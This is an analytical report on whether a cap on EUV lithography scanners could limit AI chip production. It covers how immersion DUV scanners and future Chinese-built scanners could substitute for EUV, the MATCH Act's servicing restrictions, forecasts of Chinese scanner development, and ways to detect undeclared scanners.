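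SMIC does not publish how many 7-nanometre wafers it makes, but Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026 gives a rough idea. If 60 large dies fit on a wafer and a third of them work, the target requires about 7,000 wafers a month, or about 11,000 if only 20 per cent work. If each die were as fast as an Nvidia A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, all 1.6 million would match the computing power of about 100,000 Rubin accelerators, roughly 1 per cent of the 11 million accelerators the world may add in 2026. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts China's output of AI chips in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent of that of American companies.

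China plans to make far more chips at 7 nanometres or below. Goldman Sachs expects its supply of these wafers to grow 46 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, while domestic demand grows 17 per cent, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. The bank puts the initial shortfall at 92 per cent of demand. At those growth rates, supply would multiply by 44 in ten years and cover nearly three-quarters of demand. SMIC may not be the only Chinese producer, since TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026) reports that Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker, is moving to 7 nanometres.

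### How many immersion DUV scanners replace one EUV scanner

Immersion DUV scanners need more passes, but they are also much faster. Most of those that China bought in 2024 belong to ASML's NXT:1980Fi series, which the American Enterprise Institute rates at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. The think tank calculates a ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year, which assumes that a scanner runs at 275 an hour without ever stopping. If it runs 80 per cent of the time instead:

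passes per immersion DUV scanner per year = 275 × 0.8 × 8,760 ≈ 1.9 million

This is more than three times the 591,000 passes that Patel assumes for an EUV scanner. One immersion DUV scanner can therefore use three passes in place of each EUV pass and still match the EUV scanner's output.

The next table uses the think tank's range of two to four passes at 7 nanometres and an assumed range of three to six at 5 nanometres, because SMIC does not disclose how many it needs there. The last column also accounts for yield, using 57 per cent for large AI chips made with EUV, 33 per cent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 20 per cent for its 5-nanometre process.

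| Process | Immersion passes per EUV pass | Immersion DUV scanners per EUV scanner, same number of wafers | Same number of working AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, low | 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 nm, high | 4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 nm, low | 3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 nm, high | 6 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

At 7 nanometres, one or two immersion DUV scanners could replace one EUV scanner, and at 5 nanometres, three to five could. These numbers would roughly double if the EUV scanner ran as fast as the best machines of 2022, or if the immersion DUV scanners ran at only half the assumed speed.

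The table counts only the layers that would otherwise use EUV. When yields are low, a fab must start more wafers, and each one also needs its ordinary layers. At 5 nanometres, these extra ordinary layers could occupy about three more scanners, although older models that print without water could do much of that work. The fab would also need more machines for etching, coating and measuring.

Scanners do not seem to limit Huawei's production. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps on a 7-nanometre wafer. Even if immersion DUV scanners did all of them, making Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take only three to six machines, and Chinese companies bought about 90 in 2024 alone. Low yields and shortages of memory and packaging are likelier obstacles. A cap on immersion DUV scanners would therefore do little to limit China's AI chip production in the next year or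 two, though it could matter later if China overcame those problems.

### AI performance per wafer

So far the comparison has been between chips of the same generation. But EUV scanners now print 3-nanometre AI chips, and a 7-nanometre wafer holds much less computing power. According to Patel, an A100 does 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, while a Rubin accelerator does about 5,000 trillion. The A100 has one large die and Rubin has two, so the difference per die is about eightfold. That changes the exchange rate between scanners:

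3-nanometre wafers from one EUV scanner per year = 591,000 ÷ 20 ≈ 30,000

7-nanometre wafers for the same arithmetic = 30,000 × 8 × 1.75 (for SMIC's lower yield) ≈ 420,000

Printing the finest layers of those wafers would take about four immersion DUV scanners, at 19 passes per wafer. If the same type of scanner also printed all the remaining layers, the fab would need about 17. The gap would be smaller for a new 7-nanometre chip designed for today's AI models, because Nvidia has improved its designs as well as moving to finer processes.

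Patel's interviewer made a similar point in their March 2026 conversation. He said the B100, a 2024 chip, was only about three times faster than the A100 for the same type of arithmetic, and that part of the gain came from better design. He asked why chipmakers wouldn't make new AI chips in old 7-nanometre fabs if EUV became the bottleneck, and suggested that this might provide another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

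Patel replied that arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs an AI model. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across many. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 160 chips to serve its model. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, but at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. A finer process fits more computation onto each chip, so less data has to leave it and the chip spends less time waiting for data than an older one would.

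Patel compared two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and its successor Blackwell. Blackwell's arithmetic is two or three times as fast, but he says it performs about 20 times better when both serve certain large models at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Both generations use the same class of process, so the difference came from better networking and design rather than finer transistors. Engineers could also apply some of these improvements to 7-nanometre chips. Patel says that other improvements in Rubin would be impossible at 7 nanometres, but he does not estimate how much performance would be lost.

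Designers can also put more dies in one package so that data travels a shorter distance. Huawei did this when it moved from one die to two in its Ascend accelerators. Patel replies that packaging helps leading-edge chips just as much, so it would not close the gap.

He concedes, though, that the world may return to 7-nanometre AI chips if computing power becomes valuable enough to justify their cost and electricity use. A tight cap would make that more likely by raising the price of computing power. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), by analysts linked to a Washington think tank that supports tighter controls, argues that China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In their view, the extra electricity is less of a problem for China because it is adding energy sources ten times as fast as the United States.

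The stricter the cap, the more immersion DUV scanners matter. Low and colleagues cite a count of about 180 DUV scanners that China imported from 2021 to 2024. The count probably covers only immersion models, because in 2024 alone ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners of all types, and more than half went to China. At 17 immersion DUV scanners to one EUV scanner, 180 could match the AI computing power from about ten EUV scanners, or 3 gigawatts of chips a year, if they printed nothing else. That is small beside the 90 gigawatts that the EUV scanners of mid-2026 could make. But if the parties limited AI chip production to 12 gigawatts a year, enough to hold the world's stock at 60 gigawatts, 3 gigawatts would be a quarter of the permitted total.

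### Memory makers could switch more easily

The greater risk to a cap may come from ordinary DRAM made by companies that can already buy EUV scanners. By Patel's figures, memory accounts for about 800,000 of the 2 million EUV passes needed for each gigawatt of AI chips. Immersion DUV scanners can print those layers too. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, uses them with multipatterning for two recent generations of DRAM, which Micron, the American memory maker, also made without EUV. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT should reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020.

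If all memory makers did this, and logic makers received the EUV scanners they gave up, a gigawatt would need only about 1.2 million EUV passes. The ceiling for 314 scanners would rise from 93 gigawatts a year to about 155. Replacing the EUV passes used for memory would take 130 to 260 immersion DUV scanners, or one to two years of ASML's current production.

Switching back to immersion DUV would raise memory makers' costs, because single EUV exposures are more cost-effective than multipatterning, as Fouquet told analysts in July. The newest DRAM designs also rely on EUV, and redesigning them would take time. But a company could switch openly without breaking a cap that covered only EUV. Negotiators could account for this by assuming from the start that memory will not need EUV and setting the cap lower.

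### Why immersion DUV scanners are harder to cover

There are many more immersion DUV scanners than EUV scanners. ASML shipped 129 immersion DUV scanners in 2024 and 131 in 2025, and it expects to ship about 130 in 2026. It plans to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and is considering another 30 per cent increase in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 220 scanners a year.

Fabs began using immersion scanners in the mid-2000s, so a rough estimate of the installed base has to go back that far. If ASML shipped an average of 60 to 80 a year from 2007 to 2023, it had delivered about 1,350 to 1,700 by mid-2026. Most are probably still working, since chipmakers rarely scrap a lithography machine. The world therefore has perhaps 1,500 immersion DUV scanners, not counting Nikon's, which is about five times the number of EUV scanners. Four inspection teams that could check every EUV scanner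 in forty working days would need most of a year to check the immersion scanners.

Public figures for individual countries are unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) later carried a correction from ASML, which said 600 was its target for yearly production capacity worldwide. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says over 300 ASML systems operate in China. That seems too low to include every type of machine, given how many ASML has sold there.

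Companies other than ASML also make immersion DUV scanners. Nikon sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the following year, but it plans to deliver a new prototype to a major chipmaker by 2027. Japan would therefore have to be a party to any limit on deliveries, and so would China, where companies have begun to build a few scanners of their own.

Immersion DUV scanners print a wide range of chips that have nothing to do with AI, and leading-edge fabs also use them alongside EUV for many layers. A wafer pass on an immersion DUV scanner is therefore weaker evidence that a fab is making advanced chips than a pass on an EUV scanner, which is fairly good evidence. A fab can use the same immersion scanner to make an ordinary 28-nanometre chip or a 7-nanometre AI chip, depending on how often it exposes each layer and what it does between exposures.

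### The existing controls on DUV

The United States and the Netherlands have tried to separate advanced from ordinary uses by restricting certain models and buyers. They and Japan reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023. That June, the Netherlands announced rules requiring licences for ASML's better immersion models, the NXT:2000i and later. In a press report reposted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, ASML's finance chief, Dassen, said that he expected to get no licences for those models in 2024. He also said that American rules would keep the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i from "a handful" of advanced Chinese fabs.

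Other Chinese fabs could still buy the older models, which were good enough to make 7-nanometre chips. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the machines China bought in 2024, mostly older models, could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. It concludes that governments should control scanners by their capability rather than the buyer's stated use. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department also restricted software that prepares DUV scanners for multipatterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own.

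Controls on buyers have had gaps as well. The United States put SMIC on its list of restricted companies in 2020 but continued to license some equipment sales to it, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. SemiAnalysis describes two neighbouring fab buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. One is under American restrictions and works on advanced logic, while the other can import equipment freely because it officially runs only older processes. IAPS notes that American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to carry out inspections in China.

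### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would close these gaps by treating China as a single destination. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban selling or servicing immersion DUV scanners anywhere in China and cut off all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). Lawmakers later softened other parts of the bill, but Tom's Hardware reports that the restrictions on immersion DUV survived in full.

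In June, Baumgartner (2026) offered a less absolute version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give allies 240 days to adopt matching controls, instead of 150, with a possible 60-day extension. Officials would normally refuse licences for sales. Servicing, which is defined to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training as well as repairs, would also require a licence. The main provisions do not ban servicing, though a later clause implies that officials would normally refuse those licences too. The amendment would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China and would expire after five years.

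The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters had tied it to the defence bill, which Congress aimed to pass by the end of the year. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and that Congress might leave it out and return to it in 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

The servicing clause matters more than the ban on sales, because Chinese companies already have so many scanners. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, but that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining the machines. CNAS cites an expert who says the scanners need servicing by ASML about every six months, and who expects serious deterioration within a year without it. Neither forecast has been tested on a large fleet. Dassen has warned that a full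 servicing ban would reduce ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent.

The Dutch government fears that the act would push China to develop its own equipment faster. The CNAS analysts reply that China decided long ago to develop its own equipment and that new restrictions will not change this goal, while losing ASML's support would force Chinese engineers to spend time keeping old machines running. Both could be right, since a servicing ban might slow China for a few years and still leave it more independent afterwards.

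An agreed cap would be much harder to enforce if China could maintain its immersion DUV scanners without ASML. The threat of losing ASML's service is one of the few penalties that could make China obey limits on those scanners. If the United States cut off service before negotiations began, China would have less to lose by refusing to join, and its engineers would learn to manage without ASML. Negotiators could, however, offer to restore servicing in exchange for inspections.

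### Three ways to cover them

| Option | Scanners covered | What the parties would check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | All, perhaps 1,500 | Location and deliveries of every scanner | Ordinary chips would bear most of the cost |
| Best models only | Those above a threshold for speed and alignment | Deliveries and upgrades of those models | SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips with lesser ones |
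| Monitoring at advanced fabs | Those in fabs that make advanced logic or DRAM | Products, masks and number of exposures | Undeclared advanced production in ordinary fabs |

Capping immersion DUV scanners as well would leave the fewest gaps. But a limit on deliveries strict enough to restrain AI chip production would also restrain production of chips for cars and appliances, which fabs make in far greater numbers. The parties could instead register every immersion DUV scanner without limiting the number. The register would be slow to compile, though ASML's sales and service records would provide most of the entries. It would show where a country could expand advanced production.

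Covering only the best models would be the least burdensome option but also the weakest. It resembles the Dutch rules of 2023, and a Chinese buyer could still get the NXT:1980Fi. A lower threshold would help with new deliveries but not with the hundreds of older machines already in China. Small differences between models matter less for multipatterning than one might expect, because in the spacer method a film's thickness sets the distance between lines.

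Monitoring advanced fabs would target what the parties care about. Inspectors at these fabs could compare the masks and exposures for each layer with the declared process. A fab that exposed the same layer three or four times, with spacer films in between, would be making fine features whatever scanner model it used. Facility-based export controls have worked badly in China partly because foreign officials could not enter the buildings, and an agreement would give inspectors that right. Inspectors could treat buildings joined by a wafer bridge as one fab. They could also buy chips on the open market and take them apart, as TechInsights did with the Kirin 9030, to see whether an undeclared fab had made them. This check would miss chips that went straight into a government data centre.

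Hiding such production in an ordinary fab would be easier than hiding an EUV scanner, because the fab would have a legitimate reason to own everything it needed, though it would need unusually large quantities. To match the AI computing power that one EUV scanner can produce in a year, a country would have to process about 420,000 wafers a year at 7 nanometres, or 35,000 a month. That is at least three times what Huawei needs to meet its entire 2026 target, so inspectors would be looking for a very large operation.

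Under a moderate cap on EUV scanner deliveries, the parties could therefore begin by registering immersion DUV scanners and monitoring advanced fabs, without limiting DUV deliveries. To hold AI chip production near 12 gigawatts a year, they would also have to count AI chips made with immersion DUV scanners against each country's share.

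## How soon China could build its own scanners

All of China's 7- and 14-nanometre production runs on ASML's scanners, according to Patel, so foreign governments can still limit how much that production grows. They would lose that control if Chinese companies could build such machines. By late 2026 China had a prototype EUV machine that generated light but had not made working chips, and a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun building immersion DUV scanners in small numbers. Most outside forecasts put Chinese EUV scanners in volume production in the second half of the 2030s or later.

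### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed China's prototype EUV scanner in December. A team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished it early that year. It fills nearly an entire factory floor because the team couldn't make it as compact as ASML's machines and built it much larger to get more power. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

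The team includes former ASML engineers who work under false names. Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without them. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV scanners and try to reassemble them, while a camera films each desk. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

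This account comes from unnamed sources. Asia Times noted that Global Times published a commentary attacking it but did not deny that the laboratory exists. Huawei has since confirmed that China has no EUV production. Its executive Richard Yu said in October 2026 that the country still relied on DUV while researchers worked on EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

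### Chinese light sources

In the same month Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source that produces just over 15 watts. About 90 per cent of its components are Chinese, and the company needs another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's most powerful production source delivers 600 watts, about 40 times as much.

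A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reportedly produced about 100 watts of EUV light by vaporising tin with a laser and heating the vapour with a high-voltage current. Analysts cited by Asia Times say this method is hard to scale up and that companies usually use it to inspect masks or test photoresist. Another group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, fires a solid-state laser at tin, whereas ASML uses a carbon dioxide laser. Lin's group turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Commercial sources need about 5.5 per cent, so at Lin's efficiency the laser would have to be 1.6 times as powerful to produce as much light.

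A more powerful source shortens each exposure. ASML's 250-watt scanner spent about 29 seconds on each wafer at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, and the light was on for about 17 of those seconds. The next table keeps the other 12 seconds fixed and adjusts the exposure time for power and dose.

| Source power | Who has reached it | Wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm² | Wafers an hour at 60 mJ/cm² |
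|---|---|---|---|
| 15 watts | Langdao Silex | 12 | 4 |
| 100 watts | Harbin group | 66 | 26 |
| 250 watts | ASML, for its first high-volume scanners | 125 | 57 |
| 600 watts | ASML today | 192 | 109 |

The table assumes that the rest of the machine is as good as ASML's 250-watt model. ASML's newest scanners are faster than the last row suggests because the company has improved other parts too.

Langdao Silex is at a similar stage to Cymer in 2012, when *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) reported an output of 20 watts. Chipmakers began commercial production with EUV seven years later. But in 2012 Cymer already had five sources in chipmakers' fabs, where engineers were using them to develop processes, while Langdao Silex has shown only a source.

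Developing a powerful EUV light source does not guarantee a commercial scanner. *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) describes a pilot source from the Japanese company Gigaphoton that ran for short periods at up to 300 watts. At around 125 watts, its collector mirror wore no faster than the collectors on ASML's NXE:3400B. No company sells a scanner that uses Gigaphoton's source.

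### From light to volume production

The mirrors are the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines, according to Reuters. Zeiss takes months to make one, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state research centre, fed EUV light into the prototype's optical system in early 2025, but the optics still need a lot of work.

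Poor mirrors can cancel gains in source power. If each of a scanner's ten or so mirrors reflected 65 per cent of the light instead of 70, less than half as much would reach the wafer (0.65¹⁰ ÷ 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). A 250-watt source would then deliver only as much light as a source of about 120 watts with the better mirrors. A brighter source could make up for that loss, but not for errors in a mirror's shape, which distort the pattern.

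The stages that carry the mask and wafer have to be just as precise, since EUV layers must line up to within about one nanometre. In December 2025 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, won a government contract for a DUV machine that aligns layers to within 15 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. ASML's best immersion DUV scanners achieve 2.5 nanometres or better. SMEE's contract is a fair guide to what Chinese engineers can deliver to a customer, though they may be able to do better in a laboratory.

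Once a scanner can print good chips for a day, it must be made reliable enough to print them for years. Patel calls this stage "production hell" and says ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. In 2013, for example, the droplet nozzles ran for only 80 hours at a time. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies long-term stability and power as major obstacles for Langdao Silex.

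The toolmaker also needs a capable fab to test its machines on real wafers. ASML worked so closely with TSMC that a TSMC manager called the two companies "one team". Low and colleagues point out that Chinese chipmakers have less experience and may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another machine caused a defect. Low yields on their most advanced processes leave fewer good wafers for testing, and export controls limit the other equipment they can buy. China would also need its own EUV photoresist. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the resist the country uses, even for older DUV processes.

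The mirrors are probably the hardest part of an EUV scanner to make. Making the scanner reliable may take longer than making the mirrors, because some faults appear only after months of use, and engineers have to fix one before they can find the next.

### Immersion DUV scanners from Shanghai

China is further along with immersion DUV scanners. The state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group began producing them in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company was founded in 2023 with about $1 billion in capital and has taken over teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. It plans to make about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

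By the end of July Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and fabs had begun to test them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). If so, it had already made all the machines it planned for the year. JP Morgan's analysts noted that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that fabs can rely on for thousands of wafers, though some news reports called this mass production. Aishengna has not published its scanner's speed or alignment accuracy.

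The scanner's design appears to be old, and many of its parts are foreign. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison with an ASML model from 2008 and reports that late deliveries of Japanese components limited 2026 output to about five scanners. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Zeiss made the projection lenses, although Zeiss says ASML is its only customer for lithography optics. Japan and Germany could still slow production by keeping such parts out of China, at least until Chinese suppliers learn to make them.

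Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic scanners. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use one in production. That is changing, partly because since late 2025 the government has required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Chipmakers also fear losing access to ASML. "For Chinese customers it may be this or nothing," the researcher Sanne van der Lugt says in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

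### The forecasts

The most detailed public forecast is one that Low and colleagues made in June 2026 for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and The Substrate, a publication on chips. They predict when Chinese scanners will enter large-scale commercial use, which comes much later than a first working machine. They measure how long ASML and its customers took to get from one milestone to another, then add that time to the date China reached the first.

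| Target | Time the industry took | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm process (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | 27 years, from ASML's first commercial DUV scanner (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first comparable sales, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | 8 to 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to its 2015 model or TSMC's 7 nm process | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033–2036 |
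| 5 nm with EUV | 23 years, from the first commercial EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm process (2020) | National plan of 2015, or the larger effort from 2021 | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | 12 to 14 years, from ASML's demonstration machines (2006–2008) to 2020 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037–2039 |

Patel is more optimistic about DUV. He is sure China will make DUV scanners entirely from its own parts by 2030, and he thinks it could build about 100 a year, though he calls that number a wild guess. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to be able to make them in volume yet. If China then took five to seven years to reach volume production, as ASML did, it would get there between 2035 and 2037, only slightly earlier than Low and colleagues expect.

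Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to produce immersion DUV scanners in volume between 2028 and 2031 but think it unlikely to develop EUV scanners within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that the analysts studied patents on light sources and lasers and judged China to be about where ASML was in 2004. Patents are an uncertain guide because a secret project may not file any, and patents on lasers reveal little about mirrors.

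According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said in 2024 that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in chipmaking. In January 2026 he reportedly put China's EUV technology eight generations behind ASML's. Few people know better how hard the work is, but he also has a reason to reassure investors. Independent experts in South Korea were similarly pessimistic. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that they doubted China could develop a viable EUV scanner within ten years. One suggested that China publicises prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls are futile.

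The official target of 2028 is for working chips from a single prototype, so it is closer to these forecasts than it looks. China could meet that target and still be a decade away from volume production.

### How far ASML's history is a guide

Low and colleagues base their forecast on a single company, ASML, so the result depends heavily on which milestones they choose. They compare the Shenzhen machine to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. But those machines could process wafers, if only five an hour, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Shenzhen prototype has not exposed one. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001. The same method gives 2044 if it starts from that date, and 2034 if it starts from Cymer's 20-watt sources of 2012, which resemble the one that Langdao Silex showed in 2026.

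The method also leaves out the companies that failed. Nikon and Canon had decades of experience with scanners and still did not bring an EUV machine to market. A forecast based only on ASML gives a date for China's success without accounting for the chance that China fails.

Other considerations suggest an earlier date, especially for immersion DUV. Waiting for better scanners was only part of the reason TSMC took until 2018 to reach 7 nanometres. It also spent years developing and selling each of several coarser generations of chips first. SMIC already has a 7-nanometre process that works on ASML's machines, so a Chinese scanner would only have to replace one machine in an existing production line. Domestic immersion DUV therefore seems more likely in the early 2030s than the mid-2030s.

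The five machines under test do not contradict Low and colleagues' forecast, which is for large-scale production at 7 nanometres. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents Aishengna's July start as an embarrassment for the forecast, which was barely a month old, but Low and colleagues had already cited Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027. A better test of the forecast will be whether Aishengna delivers its 20 machines in 2027 and whether chipmakers use them for critical layers.

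China's main advantage in EUV is knowing what worked. ASML spent years on light sources that used xenon before it switched to tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They have also hired former ASML staff, and Low and colleagues report that China has hacked the company several times. This knowledge saves the most time when engineers copy ASML's design. Lin's and Harbin's solid-state lasers avoid ASML's patents and draw on a strong Chinese laser industry, but they depart from the only design that has worked in volume production.

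AI could shorten the path further. Low and colleagues mention that it could help write the millions of lines of software an EUV scanner needs and replace some physical experiments with simulations. Suppose design, software and analysis take up a third of the 12 to 14 years between a demonstration machine and volume production, and AI makes that work ten times faster. The forecast then moves from 2037–2039 to about 2033–2035. If AI also halved the time for everything else, such as polishing mirrors and testing machines in fabs, the forecast would move to around 2030. These numbers are guesses, but they show that the date depends mostly on how much AI speeds up physical work. Automated laboratories and robots might help, but testing whether a mirror lasts a year may still take much of a year.

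China seems most likely to reach volume production of its own EUV scanners in the second half of the 2030s. It could happen in the early 2030s if AI greatly speeds up engineering, or after 2040 if the mirrors prove as hard for China to make as Zeiss's long lead suggests.

### How many Chinese scanners would weaken a cap

A government that wanted AI chips badly enough could build many slow scanners and run them at a loss rather than wait for a commercially viable one. A cap would encourage this by making AI chips scarcer.

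A tenth of the 314 EUV scanners in operation is about 31. At Patel's rate, they make 18.6 million wafer passes a year, enough for about 9 gigawatts of AI chips. The number of Chinese scanners that would match them is:

scanners needed = 18,600,000 ÷ (wafers an hour × share of time running × 8,760)

The next table takes its speeds for the first three rows from the earlier estimates at 60 millijoules. The running times are assumptions.

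| Chinese scanner | Wafers an hour | Share of time running | Passes per scanner a year | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-watt source | 4 | 50% | 17,500 | 1,060 |
| 100-watt source | 26 | 60% | 137,000 | 136 |
| 250-watt source | 57 | 80% | 399,000 | 47 |
| Same speed as ASML's by Patel's estimate | 75 | 90% | 591,000 | 31 |

China would need more than three times as many scanners as ASML has in operation worldwide if it used the light source shown in October 2026, but fewer than 50 if it used a 250-watt source.

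Building them in quantity would also take time. Suppose China made 5 EUV scanners in the first year and 20 in each later year, the rate at which Aishengna plans to start making immersion DUV scanners. China would reach 47 scanners in the fourth year, enough to match a tenth of today's EUV fleet if they were 250-watt machines. With 100-watt machines it would need 136, which it would reach in the eighth year. If production began in 2031, which is earlier than most forecasts allow, those years would be 2034 and 2038. If it began in 2037, the 250-watt machines would reach that level in 2040.

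China could build its own immersion DUV scanners sooner than EUV scanners, but each would add less AI computing power. By the earlier estimate, 17 ASML immersion scanners provide as much as one EUV scanner, so China would need about 530 to match 31 EUV scanners. Building that many would take more than 25 years at 20 a year, or a little over five at the 100 a year that Patel considers possible, and longer if the Chinese machines were slower than ASML's. In the meantime, they could replace ASML machines that China could no longer buy or service, which would weaken the threat to withdraw service.

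How much 9 gigawatts matters depends on the cap. If the parties only froze the number of EUV scanners, undeclared Chinese production of 9 gigawatts a year would add a tenth to a ceiling of about 90 gigawatts. If they capped AI chip production at 12 gigawatts a year, it would raise the world total by three-quarters. Under that stricter cap, five of the 250-watt machines, the number built in the first year of this example, could make nearly 1 gigawatt of AI chips a year, or 8 per cent of the permitted total. The parties would therefore need to find undeclared scanners while there were still only a few.

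## Detecting scanners that are missing from the register

ASML's records would give the parties a nearly complete list of ASML's scanners but would not include anyone else's. Most ways of tracking a registered scanner also depend on ASML, which assigns the serial number, receives the telemetry and supplies the spare parts. If another company built scanners in secret, the parties would need other ways to find them, preferably before the machines had made many chips.

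### Which machines a cap needs to find

A secret programme would probably start with a laboratory prototype. It would then need a pilot line, where a fab tests a few machines on real wafers, before it could build a production fleet. The table shows the estimated potential output of each stage, based on the earlier figures for slower Chinese scanners.

| Stage | Example | Gigawatts of AI chips a year |
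|---|---|---|
| Laboratory prototype | One scanner with a 100-watt source | 0.07 |
| Pilot line | Five scanners with 250-watt sources | 1 |
| Production fleet | 47 scanners with 250-watt sources | 9 |

A prototype does the least harm to a cap, but it is the most useful stage to detect because its maker would still need years to build a fleet. If the parties only froze the number of ASML's scanners, they could tolerate a pilot line, which would add about 1 per cent to a ceiling of 90 gigawatts a year, but they would have to find a fleet while its maker was still building it. If they limited AI chip production to 12 gigawatts a year, a pilot line would matter much more, so they would need to find the toolmaker before it delivered its first few machines.

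A single working prototype could matter if the agreement also had to prevent small secret AI projects. It could supply about 27,000 AI chips a year, which would draw about 70 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, so a government could hide those chips by spreading them over seven or eight sites. They expect that as dangerous AI systems come to need fewer chips, the search for hidden computing capacity will fail before other kinds of enforcement do.

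### Signs visible without consent

Wasil and colleagues list five verification methods that a government can use without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These methods are mainly aimed at secret data centres and AI training, but all five could also help to find scanners. The next table applies them to the signs that a scanner programme would leave.

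| Sign | Earliest useful stage | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment of specialists | Before a prototype | Few people have built an EUV scanner | Shows ambition rather than progress |
| Purchases of optics, lasers and stages | Prototype | Few companies can make them | Used parts and domestic suppliers |
| Customs and financial records | Prototype | Large programmes leave many records | Middlemen, shell companies and state budgets |
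| Whistleblowers | Any | Insiders know what a building contains | Secrecy and fear of punishment |
| Construction, power and gas supply | Pilot line | Satellites can date the work | Cannot identify the machine inside |
| EUV masks and photoresist | Pilot line | Of little use without an EUV light source | Small research orders and domestic production |

Mirrors are probably the best parts to watch. Building five EUV scanners would take about 50 mirrors and the machines to polish, coat and measure them. But even carefully controlled optics can be diverted. If Zeiss sells lithography optics only to ASML, as it says, then the Zeiss lenses that Stanciuc describes in China's immersion DUV scanner did not come directly from Zeiss. No one warned publicly about the lenses until journalists found them.

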